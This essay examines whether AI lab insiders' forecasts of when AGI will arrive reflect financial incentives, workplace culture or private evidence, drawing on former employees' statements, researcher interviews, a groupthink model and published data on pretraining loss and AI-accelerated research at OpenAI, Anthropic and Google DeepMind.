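| **Ilya Sutskever** (left OpenAI, May 2024) | Possibly this decade (July 2023) | 5 to 20 years (November 2025) | A rival AI lab |

Kokotajlo's case is the most informative, because he was willing to lose a lot of money. OpenAI required departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, or else lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times put it at about $1.7 million. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back anyone's vested equity, but Kokotajlo had already shown he was prepared to lose his.

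Kokotajlo forecast early dates before he had a stake in OpenAI and continued to do so after that stake ended. In 2021, the year before he joined the company, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed forecast of rapid progress. While at OpenAI, he gave a median forecast of four years for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs, in a published discussion. By the time he and his co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, his median for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028. It later moved to around 2030, and in spring 2026 he moved his forecast for AI that automates coding to an earlier date. These changes are fairly small and go in both directions.

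His new position isn't neutral either, since his nonprofit became famous for predicting an early date. But he moved that date back even though doing so invited mockery.

Hinton may have moved the other way after leaving Google. In March 2023, while still at the company, he told CBS that he had once expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years but now thought it might take 20 years or less. Two months later, just after resigning, he gave a range of 5 to 20 years "without much confidence". The second answer fits inside the first, so he may only have been more specific. He said he had left so that he could talk about AI's dangers without worrying about the effect on Google. Any influence Google had on his public statements probably made him sound less alarmed.

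Sutskever's dates look later after he left OpenAI, but perhaps only because he worded them differently. In July 2023, he and an OpenAI colleague wrote that superintelligence could arrive this decade. In November 2025, he told Patel that AI able to learn as well as people, and then surpass them, was 5 to 20 years away. The early end of that range is 2030, so the two statements are compatible. At the time of the interview, he was running Safe Superintelligence, which investors had valued at $32 billion. He also told Patel that progress now depended more on new research ideas than on scaling. That view is convenient for someone whose lab has much less computing power than OpenAI, but it could equally be why he thought a small lab was worth starting.

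Karpathy best fits the idea that people give later dates once they have nothing to sell. He told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, and described his timelines as far more pessimistic than those he heard at AI parties in San Francisco. But we can't tell whether leaving OpenAI changed his mind, because we have no dated forecast from his time there. He joined Anthropic in May 2026, so a new forecast from him would be a rare test of whether joining a lab makes someone's dates earlier.

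Aschenbrenner's case is the least informative about the effect of losing a financial stake, because he replaced it with another. He was already starting his fund when he published his forecast, two months after OpenAI dismissed him.

### Why leavers aren't typical

Only Kokotajlo, Hinton and Sutskever gave dates both before and after leaving, and none of them clearly moved to a much later date because they no longer had a financial stake. This is a very small and unusual sample. Kokotajlo and Hinton left partly because they were alarmed, so they were unlikely to think that AGI was far away. Someone who concluded that AGI was 30 years away might move to another industry, where journalists wouldn't ask for her forecast.

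Exit agreements make the problem worse. A former employee who thinks her old company exaggerates may have promised not to criticise it, and if she still owns shares, criticism could lower their value. People who deliberately exaggerated have even less reason to admit it. The public record therefore contains too few accounts from the former employees who would best support the incentive explanation.

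In a fairer test, researchers would anonymously survey everyone who leaves a lab, shortly before they go and again a year later, about when they expect AGI. They would also survey colleagues who stayed, because everyone's forecast might change in a year when AI improves unusually fast, and record who had sold their shares. If those who sold moved their forecasts later and those who kept their shares did not, that would be good evidence of an incentive effect.

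### Similar incentives, different dates

If money determined the dates, leaders with similar financial stakes should give similar dates. The gap between Amodei's and Hassabis's dates in 2025 could be due to Anthropic's greater need for outside investors. Yann LeCun's skepticism is harder to explain by money. As Meta's chief AI scientist, he spent years saying that language models would not lead to human-level AI while Meta was spending billions of dollars on them. His pay and his employer's plans both gave him reasons to be more enthusiastic.

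LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded a company to develop a different kind of AI, for which he raised about $1 billion in 2026. Scepticism about the leading approach now helps him raise money, just as confidence in it helps Altman. But he was sceptical long before he had a start-up to fund, so someone who first encountered his views in 2026 could easily mistake fundraising for their cause.

His case also shows a weakness in the critics' argument. Almost any date suits somebody's business, so finding an incentive after hearing the date proves little. To support the incentive explanation, critics need to use it to make a prediction beforehand, for example that a founder's dates will move earlier in the months before a funding round and later once it closes.

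### Stated dates and held dates

There is reasonably good evidence that incentives affect how lab leaders present their AGI dates, but less evidence that incentives change the number of years they state. Leaders choose which milestone to date, whether to give a central forecast or an earliest possibility, and when to give no year at all. Anthropic gave officials a date when it wanted policies that depended on urgency. It was more cautious when selling shares under threat of lawsuits, even though it was asking for the most money then. Nobody has shown that a leader privately expects AGI later than he says in public.

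What people do with their own money is a better guide to when they really expect AGI than what they say. In October 2025, OpenAI let current and former staff sell up to $10.3 billion of shares, and they sold $6.6 billion. In Anthropic's public offering, the company sold nearly all the shares, and existing shareholders sold only about 2% (Anthropic, 2026). These people seem to believe in their companies, but shareholders often can't sell as much as they like in a public offering, and someone can expect Anthropic to make a profit without expecting AGI by 2030.

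None of this rules out sincere wishful thinking. An engineer who has owned shares for five years may have come to expect AGI two years sooner than she would have without them. Selling the shares might not change her mind, because by then she would have plenty of other reasons to believe the date, and most of her friends would expect AGI by the same date.

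## Does working at a lab change what people believe?

Working at a lab probably makes some people expect AGI sooner, but nobody has published forecasts from the same employees before and after they joined. The most direct evidence comes from Hao, who told Big Think that the beliefs of people she had followed at OpenAI for years had "dramatically shifted" since they started there. She didn't say whether their AGI forecasts had changed. Interviews with researchers also indicate that labs and universities treat talk of very advanced AI quite differently. These norms could make academics' forecasts too late as well as lab staff's too early.

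### The 25 interviews

Field's essay draws on interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) describe in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

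The main subject was AI that automates AI research, which is a different milestone from AGI. Most current lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to this automation through incremental improvement. Academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. The four former lab researchers had mixed views. Colleagues' influence may wear off after people leave, or doubters may have been more likely to leave, but four people are too few to tell.

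An interviewee's employer was far from a perfect predictor of their opinion. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. By Field's count, 12 of the 21 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected scaling trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. At least five of those 12 did not work at a lab, since only seven interviewees were current lab researchers.

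Field and his co-authors found seven of the interviewees by searching for papers on subjects such as intelligence explosions (AI improving itself faster and faster), eight through conference workshops, and the other ten through recommendations and professional contacts. They asked people to suggest others whose views might differ from their own, which should have brought in more sceptics. But many of the academics already worked on closely related subjects, so they may have taken the idea more seriously than most academics do. If so, the real divide is wider than it appears from the interviews.

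The classification of answers is a bigger weakness. Field identified the themes without a second reader. The team used Claude to classify people's positions on each main question, one transcript at a time. Their sample prompt includes the interviewee's type of organisation. If the prompt about the path to automated research also included it, that label could have affected how Claude classified ambiguous answers and made the divide look sharper than it was. Hiding the label and having a second person classify the same transcripts would show whether this happened.

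Interviewees attributed the divide to self-selection, hype and experience. A former lab researcher put most weight on experience, saying that people inside the labs remember what AI could do two and four years earlier, as well as the arguments that progress would stall, which "just turned out to be false".

The failure of those arguments is evidence, and most of it is public. But lab staff may remember failed objections better than their own failed projects, and a fair count would include both.

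### Life inside a lab

All the current lab researchers told Field and colleagues that their workplaces regularly discussed AI improving itself. One was impressed that leaders raised their worries unprompted and encouraged staff to think about them. Another said these discussions happened even among people who didn't believe in AGI, so the labs evidently employ some doubters and let them talk. OpenAI also holds a yearly vote on when AGI will arrive. A recruit can learn from the vote what her colleagues expect, but their estimates differed widely, so the vote can't have put much pressure on her to pick a particular year.

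Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco journalist who studied sociology and says she belongs to no camp in the arguments over AI, has interviewed researchers from frontier labs. She told the podcast 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that she spoke with each of them for an hour, off the record, and asked among other things what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all of them had no idea. Most of the people she knew in the industry, whatever their politics, expected AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years. Many also thought that somebody would build AGI whether or not they took part.

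Sun's account is useful because people speaking off the record have less reason to repeat the company line. But she didn't say how many people she interviewed, some were her friends, and nobody else can check what they told her. Expecting job losses soon is also different from expecting AGI soon. And lab staff could agree because the labs hired people who already held the same views.

Sun also found that lab culture reaches people before they are hired. Young workers in San Francisco joke about a "permanent underclass" of everyone who fails to get a stake in AI before it takes their job. She thinks few of them believe this literally, but she has met many who sought jobs at labs partly because of it. One friend, a doctoral student at Berkeley, told Sun that about half of the students in the friend's cohort had decided to graduate early to work at AI labs. If researchers asked these students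 on their first day at work when they expected AGI, early dates would look like the result of self-selection, even though the labs' culture had helped to produce them.

The culture may be specific to the San Francisco area as much as to a few companies. In Qureshi's summary of their interview, Sun describes San Francisco's AI researchers as living in "very insular communities" that misjudge what the public wants. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that Silicon Valley had a "completely different mindset" from Europe's.

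Hao says people at OpenAI changed their minds because they live in echo chambers, where everyone they talk to each day is a fervent believer. Part of her explanation is that these colleagues are talented and respected. Deferring to able colleagues can be sensible, though much less so if they are all relying on each other. Hao had unusual access to the company, as Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* notes, and she based her book *Empire of AI* on interviews with more than 260 people. She is a severe critic who compares OpenAI to a colonial empire, so she may see indoctrination where someone friendlier would see learning. The people she followed lived through years of fast progress, which also changed the minds of many people who had never worked at a lab.

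According to Hao, public scepticism after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 made OpenAI's developers more sure of their approach. Staff who ignored the critics may have been stubborn, but they were closer to the truth about whether progress would continue. In August 2026, Field wrote that AI had already passed some of the milestones his interviewees had named as signs of self-improving AI.

Roose, a technology journalist, drew on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for *The AGI Chronicles*. That many interviews can show what a workplace is like, but to show that it changed people's AGI timelines, a journalist would need to have asked about those timelines before they joined.

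More colourful stories are even weaker evidence. Fortune (2025) reported, from excerpts of Hao's book, that Sutskever had planned a bunker for the day AGI arrived. This suggests that Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, took AGI very seriously, but it is little evidence of what other employees believed. According to Fortune (2024), hundreds of people joined OpenAI in the year and a half after it launched ChatGPT, often from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier staff had mostly come from AI research or safety. A sales manager there could therefore work with people whose expectations about AGI were very different from those of a safety researcher's colleagues.

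### How denial can spread

Hao's echo chamber is one way colleagues could influence each other. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models another, in which people ignore bad news together even though each is acting sensibly from their own point of view.

In his model, a group works on a shared project and everyone gets the same news about its prospects. If the news is bad, each person can accept it and stop, or ignore it and carry on. Accepting it leads to better decisions, but anyone who does so gives up the pleasure of looking forward to success. Nobody has private information, so people have no reason to copy their colleagues in the belief that they know more.

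Colleagues' reactions still matter because they affect how bad the truth is. Suppose a researcher's shares will be worth $1 million if her lab's bet on scaling succeeds. Then results suggest that it won't. If her colleagues accept the news, the lab changes course and her shares are worth $400,000, so facing the truth means giving up $600,000 that she was looking forward to. If they ignore it, the lab wastes its money and her shares fall to $100,000, so facing the truth means giving up $900,000. Their denial therefore makes hers more tempting, which Bénabou calls "Mutually Assured Delusion".

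The effect reverses when colleagues' optimism is useful. Suppose their hard work produces software that sells well and keeps her shares at $700,000 even if the bet fails. Facing the truth then means accepting a loss of only $300,000, so she has less reason to avoid it. Denial that helps other people in the group therefore limits itself, instead of spreading as harmful denial does.

Bénabou also shows when the same group could settle into either realism or collective denial:

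*(1 − q) × (H − L) < (1 − α) × (−L)*

Here *q* is the initial chance of good news. *H* and *L* are the project's value after good and bad news, compared with stopping, and *L* is negative because carrying on after bad news does harm. *1 − α* is the share of each person's payoff that depends on colleagues. With invented values of 10 for *H*, −5 for *L* and 0.5 for *1 − α*, the right-hand side is 2.5. The left-hand side is 1.5 if good news is 90% likely, so the condition holds, but 4.5 if good news is 70% likely, so the condition fails.

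When the condition holds, people who care moderately about hope will face the truth if their colleagues do, and avoid it if their colleagues avoid it. When it fails, each group has only one stable outcome. A group that starts out very confident is therefore more likely to be one where either facing the truth or avoiding it could be stable. A lab that mostly hires believers would start out very confident, so self-selection could make later denial easier to sustain.

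The model also predicts that beliefs spread from leaders to employees. Employees can lose their jobs if a chief executive ignores bad news, while one employee who ignores it barely affects the chief executive. Employees should therefore tend to adopt their leader's realism or denial. Anthropic's staff survey suggests that leaders have limited influence on employees' beliefs, since a large minority gave answers that were hard to reconcile with the company's official forecast.

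There is decent evidence that having a stake in an outcome can distort people's sincere beliefs about it. In one experiment that Bénabou cites, Mayraz assigned people to be buyers or sellers at a future price and rewarded them for predicting that price accurately. Their predictions still varied with what they stood to gain.

A study of the 2008 financial crisis by Cheng and colleagues is closer to the case of the labs. Managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a home at the peak of the housing bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries, and slower to sell as prices fell. They risked their own money, so they presumably believed in the market, and they were wrong. Lab employees who hold on to their shares could likewise be sincere and mistaken. Selection could also explain the result, if people who were already optimistic about housing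 went into the mortgage business.

There is less evidence about whole organisations. Bénabou acknowledged that no formal study had yet tested this kind of thinking at the level of a firm, and he relied on investigations of disasters such as Enron and the space shuttle Columbia. Investigators look for ignored warnings after something has gone wrong, but teams that succeeded may have ignored just as many.

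### Do the labs fit the model?

Bénabou expects collective denial mainly where a new and complex technology offers large profits with a small chance of disaster, and where people have a large stake in their colleagues' decisions and few ways to exit. The labs fit part of this description well, since staff often own shares and their companies spend enormous sums on uncertain bets.

But lab staff can become less dependent on their employer. Sun mentioned pay packages of $100 million for researchers who move from one lab to another, and Anthropic's stock market listing should make it easier for its staff to sell shares. Moving to a rival lab reduces the dependence less than it seems to, because most of the rivals are making a similar bet. People also don't always use such opportunities. Enron's employees held an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved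 the money, although they could have at nearly any time.

A more serious problem is that the model explains why people believe what they would like to be true, and many lab employees are afraid of AGI. Hao met people whose voices trembled as they described AI going rogue within a couple of years and killing their families. Wishful thinking should make these people expect AGI later, since that would be more comforting. But expecting it soon can also be flattering, because it makes a person's work some of the most important in history, and it isn't obvious which feeling affects their forecasts more.

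The model seems better suited to explaining why staff who expect AGI soon might play down its dangers. If AI is dangerous, each colleague who ignores the danger makes it worse for everyone else, and Bénabou expects denial to spread under those conditions.

Bénabou's model also applies only when there is bad news for people to ignore, and most of the news about scaling was good in the years when the labs became famous. The model therefore can't explain why staff expected AGI soon in the first place, though it might explain why they would fail to revise their dates after a serious disappointment. The best time to test it would be just after a large training run had gone badly.

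### Universities have norms too

Academics interviewed by Field and colleagues spoke frankly about their own culture. A professor said that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." A doctoral student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher said academics feared they could lose funding for such talk, but this is weaker evidence because the researcher was not describing their own workplace.

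Fear of ridicule or of losing a grant mostly affects what people say. A professor who privately expects AGI in 2032 might avoid the subject in public or give a later date. An anonymous survey should reveal her real estimate. Anonymity wouldn't remove the effect of the habit of looking for flaws, because that habit can change what someone believes.

Academics also have good reason to be cautious, since AI researchers promised too much for decades and some professors have seen several of those promises fail. But scepticism becomes a problem if it stops people from examining the question. One doctoral student didn't think most AI researchers even considered the possibility of AI improving itself. People who haven't thought about a subject may give a late date because it sounds moderate.

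Bénabou's model explains less about universities than about labs. Academics have some bad news to avoid, since several interviewees worried that automated research would leave people like them without a role. But one professor's denial does little harm to another's prospects, so the model gives little reason to expect denial to spread among academics. Reputation is a more likely explanation.

The norms against talking about advanced AI have weakened since Legg described them in 2009. More recently, Grace said in *Are you feeling it?* that she had thought of superintelligence as something you "definitely shouldn't mention" if you wanted people to take you seriously, but had noticed that technology executives now talked about it freely. In 2026 a leading machine learning conference hosted a workshop on AI that improves itself. If academics were giving later dates for AGI to protect their reputations,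 their dates should now be getting earlier, even among those who have learned nothing new about AI. A survey that found academics' forecasts moving closer to those of lab staff could therefore reflect weaker norms as well as progress in AI.

### Telling colleagues' influence from experience

A new employee meets her colleagues and starts watching unreleased models improve at about the same time. Comparing her predicted date for AGI before and after she joined would show how far it moved, but not whether her colleagues or the models moved it. It would help to study people who have had much more exposure to one than the other.

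Because of secrecy inside the labs, some staff share the culture without seeing the private evidence. Gizmodo reported that Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025 according to TechSpot, wrote after leaving that the company divided its internal messages among separate workspaces with different levels of access. Two engineers could therefore have the same colleagues while only one of them saw the latest experimental results. If engineers with access predicted much earlier dates for AGI than those without it, that would suggest that evidence mattered more than culture. However, labs may give access mainly to senior staff, so a fair comparison would need people of similar rank.

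A lab could test whether colleagues influence forecasts by comparing teams. Suppose two recruits both expect AGI in 2034 and join teams with the same access to research. Most people on the first recruit's team expect AGI in 2029, and most on the second's expect it in 2036. If a year later the first recruit expects it in 2031 and the second in 2035, the research they both saw probably doesn't explain the four-year difference. One pair could differ by chance, so the lab would need to follow many pairs. It would also need to assign recruits to teams roughly at random, because otherwise people would choose managers they already agreed with.

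Lawyers and recruiters at a lab hear the same conversations as its researchers but usually see less of the research. Outside testers with early access to a model see what it can do but hear fewer of those conversations. If the lawyers' AGI forecasts moved earlier after they joined and the testers' forecasts didn't change after they got access, culture would be a better explanation than private evidence. Timing could also help distinguish the two, because evidence should move forecasts when results arrive, and in either direction, while colleagues' influence should build up slowly.

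Comparing China with the US is a rough version of this test. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that the country's AI companies cared mostly about applications and making money, and that people who discussed intelligence explosions online thought such explosions were impossible or years away. Engineers at those companies have also watched their models improve quickly. If they expect AGI later than American engineers do, seeing fast progress up close isn't enough to make people expect it soon. But this is one professor's impression from 2025, and nobody has asked engineers in both countries the same question.

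## What do insiders know that outsiders do not?

Lab staff work with people who expect AGI soon, but they also see new models, training results and productivity figures before anyone else. In the cases with known dates, outsiders learned the same facts two to ten months later. A lead that short can improve a forecast for next year, but it can't by itself explain why one person expects AGI in 2029 and another in 2050. A few kinds of secret could explain a gap that large.

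### What insiders see first

The most obvious private evidence comes from unreleased models. Staff can use them on their own problems months before the public can, and some see unfinished versions during training.

Labs can learn from training results before a model is finished. They first pretrain a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use this loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and that labs rarely share such data.

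Research plans can stay secret even longer, since a lab has little reason to publish an idea its rivals haven't had. An engineer who knows about a promising training method, or a data centre opening next year, can make a better guess about future models. But plans often fail, and she may have no better idea than anyone else whether the plan she knows about will work.

Staff also have figures on how much AI speeds up their own research, though even they find this hard to measure. In early 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a true fourfold gain would be a reason to expect AGI much sooner. But outsiders didn't know what question the staff had answered or how long they had spent on it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests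 frontier models, reviewed another Anthropic staff survey and found it weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

More objective measurements are also inconclusive. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from this increase that coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, provided the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

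### How long it stays private

Six cases give a rough idea of the delay:

| What insiders knew | Delay before outsiders knew |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI had finished GPT-4's main training run** | About 7 months |
| **OpenAI had built o1, its first reasoning model** | About 10 months |
| **OpenAI's pretraining loss had begun to fall much faster** | About 9 months (February to November 2026) |
| **AI agents at Anthropic worked more hours than employees** | About 5 months (May to October 2026) |
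| **Anthropic's private estimate of how far AI sped up its research** | About 3 months (August to November 2026) |
| **Agents' hours at Anthropic had reached six times employees' hours** | About 2 months (August to October 2026) |

Buck and Anders gave the first two figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) dates the change at OpenAI. *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the May date, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private estimate.

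The middle of the range is about six months, but the table can include only secrets that have come out. Labs may still be hiding research results from 2024, so the true average is probably longer. Some of the figures behind the third row were also much older than nine months. OpenAI, for example, had kept GPT-3.5's loss private for about four years.

However, a six-month delay puts insiders less than six months ahead, because outsiders learn from rival companies' models in the meantime. This helps explain why Buck and Anders valued inside access at only about 2.5 months of foresight. Unreleased models also aren't always very different from public ones. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) compared two unreleased Anthropic models with public ones that shared their dates, and found a difference of about three weeks' worth of progress in each pair. Each pair probably shared an underlying model, though,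 so a completely new model could be much further ahead.

### The argument that insiders' lead is small

In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), the computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor urged journalists and policymakers to stop deferring to insiders about the future of AI. Reporters had just revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were having trouble with their next models. Industry leaders who had promised years of further scaling quickly began saying instead that progress would come from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

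Narayanan and his co-authors estimated that insiders' knowledge was "at most a few months" ahead of the public's, because many companies were close to the best models and some shared their models and research openly. That lead is minor in a three-year forecast. They also thought people overestimated what insiders knew. Whistleblowers had revealed new facts about OpenAI's safety procedures, but they had mostly relied on the same speculation as everyone else about the dangers of the models themselves.

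They also dismissed technical expertise as a reason to defer. In their view, universities have just as much of it, and AI forecasts extrapolate trends so crudely that deep expertise adds little. Forecasts depend partly on business and social factors, which engineers tend to neglect.

The programmer Willison (2024) called the essay the most insightful he had seen on AI in a long time. But a reader commenting on it at AI Snake Oil asked what the claim about universities was based on, and the essay doesn't say. Whether the claim holds depends on the kind of expertise. A professor may understand the mathematics of training as well as anyone at OpenAI. But METR (2026) notes that a lab may have to spend millions of dollars on computing to learn whether a new pretraining method works on a frontier model. Few professors can afford that, so lab researchers know more about what works at scale. That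 knowledge matters less if forecasting really is crude extrapolation.

The estimate of a few months has held up fairly well, although some documented delays are longer. The essay is less convincing about why industry leaders changed their minds. Narayanan and colleagues took the sudden switch as a sign that insiders were guessing like everyone else, but figures OpenAI released two years later suggest its leaders had seen a real problem.

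### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He acknowledged that this showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do this for every token (a word or part of a word) in a test text, and average the negative logarithms:

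*loss = −average of ln(probability given to the correct token)*

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. Turning these back into probabilities, the models typically gave the correct token a chance of 37%, 40% and 47%. The test text was OpenAI's own code.

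Most of the improvement is recent. Cotra and colleagues calculate that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025, and by 0.156 a year after the trend broke in February 2026, about seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models.

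An OpenAI employee in 2024 therefore had private evidence for expecting AGI later, because pretraining was barely improving, and for expecting it sooner, because reasoning models were improving fast. Narayanan and colleagues couldn't see these figures, but they were right that it was too early to say scaling had stopped working. Raschka, also an outsider, had been arguing that pretraining had not reached its limit.

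Knowing about the change in early 2026 could have changed some forecasts a lot. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take roughly three to four years at the old rate, but about five or six months at the new one.

But the new rate may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was probably catching up. People in the field already knew that the company had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. OpenAI may have applied a backlog of ideas and spare computing power in a burst that it can't repeat. Over the whole period since GPT-4, loss fell by roughly 0.04 a year, about twice the old rate. If gw is right, careful outsiders could have guessed much of this without seeing the record.

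Other doubts concern the measurement. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, worries that the graph's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it had little test data. Two broader measures of capability show no matching break. METR researchers suggest this is because models differ in how much they gain from longer outputs, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that this is only a hypothesis.

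### How far AI speeds up the labs' own research

Anthropic's study of its own workforce gave outsiders their first detailed look at agent use inside a lab. The Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026) reports that agents in the research teams worked 19 hours for every hour employees worked. Engineers saved 5.1 times as many code changes per person as in December 2025. Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that the adopters then produced much more code. But engineers chose when to adopt agents, so those with the most to gain may have adopted them first.

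The same study shows that waiting for a person to respond holds the agents back, taking up about 80% of their interactive sessions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. All this could mean that research is about to speed up enormously, or that people will remain the bottleneck for years.

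Anthropic chose what to publish, at a time when the Guardian thought the company could list on the stock market as soon as November. Researchers quoted in the newspaper questioned Anthropic's motives, according to Bot Mutiny. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is harder to dismiss as marketing. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

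METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

Anthropic's own staff were also unsure. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in its private report the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement therefore gave outsiders nearly the right number, but it conveyed less of the doubt and was less dramatic than the private report.

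Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant. Seeing it did not make METR's staff agree on a precise answer. This supports Narayanan and colleagues' suspicion that people overrate what insiders know.

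Even so, the disclosure changed at least one outsider's mind. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a "strong update towards shorter timelines" because AI was already speeding up research much more than he had realised. Others thought the disclosure revealed less. nostalgebraist (2024), in the long-running discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, noted after the report came out that Anthropic's speed-up was visible in public test scores. Progress in OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic might simply have had the same one-off speed-up a year later.

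Google DeepMind's evidence points the other way from Anthropic's. As of October 2026, the lab had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, Decrypt reported, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to extra computing power and investment in the organisation.

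Yet on 29 November *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He may have had later models in mind, since Google released three more after Argon. He may also have been using the phrase loosely. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI now helps the lab's researchers design models, generate training data and find bugs, but Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own. AI could help in all these ways without speeding up overall progress if each improvement is also becoming harder to find.

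Outsiders can collect some of this evidence too. In July, METR set agents to work on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that human contributors need about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% improvement. The best agents made real progress, but they were better value than people only for the first few thousand dollars spent. METR tested agents working alone, so it could have missed what people achieve with agents' help. It also used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have overtaken.

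### What a secret is worth in months

METR also measures the length of tasks that AI can complete reliably, based on how long they would take a human expert. This length used to double about every seven months, but with models from late 2025 it began to double every three to four months, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026).

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI will arrive when AI can complete tasks 64 times as long as it can now, for example six months of work instead of two days. That is six more doublings, so:

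*months to wait = doublings still needed × months per doubling*

A friend at a lab could tell her several things:

| Private evidence | Wait before hearing it | Wait afterwards | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The next model is on trend** | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| **The next model is one doubling ahead (seven-month pace)** | 42 | 35 | 7 |
| **The next model is one doubling ahead (four-month pace)** | 24 | 20 | 4 |
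| **The pace has changed from seven months to four** | 42 | 24 | 18 |

The on-trend model gives her no reason to move her forecast earlier, because she had already allowed for it. The friend who tried it might still be amazed, and could easily give an earlier date without having learned anything that the trend didn't already imply.

The most useful inside information is that the pace of AI progress has changed, but this is hard to keep secret because outsiders can test each model when it comes out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four public measures it examined. An insider might have noticed the acceleration a few months sooner, though one impressive model isn't enough to distinguish a faster pace from a lucky jump.

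Each month of secrecy gives insiders a bigger advantage when progress is faster. A six-month delay covers less than one doubling at the old pace but one and a half doublings at the new pace.

### What kind of secret could explain decades?

The median LEAP expert put AGI at 2050, about 20 years later than many lab leaders do. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will double 34 times in 20 years, reaching about 17 billion times today's length. Hardly anyone who says 2050 can believe that AGI requires tasks that long. They must expect progress to slow down, or think that AI lacks something it won't gain by handling longer tasks. A preview of next year's model would give them little reason to change their minds.

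Evidence that a lab had removed a fundamental obstacle could move them much further. Legg, for example, thought that models lacked a way to memorise specific events quickly. Suppose a professor gives a 40% chance that current methods will lead to AGI by 2032, and a 60% chance that it needs a breakthrough of this kind and arrives around 2060, so her median date is around 2060. If a secret result raised the first chance to 60%, a fairly modest change, her median would move almost three decades, to 2032 or earlier.

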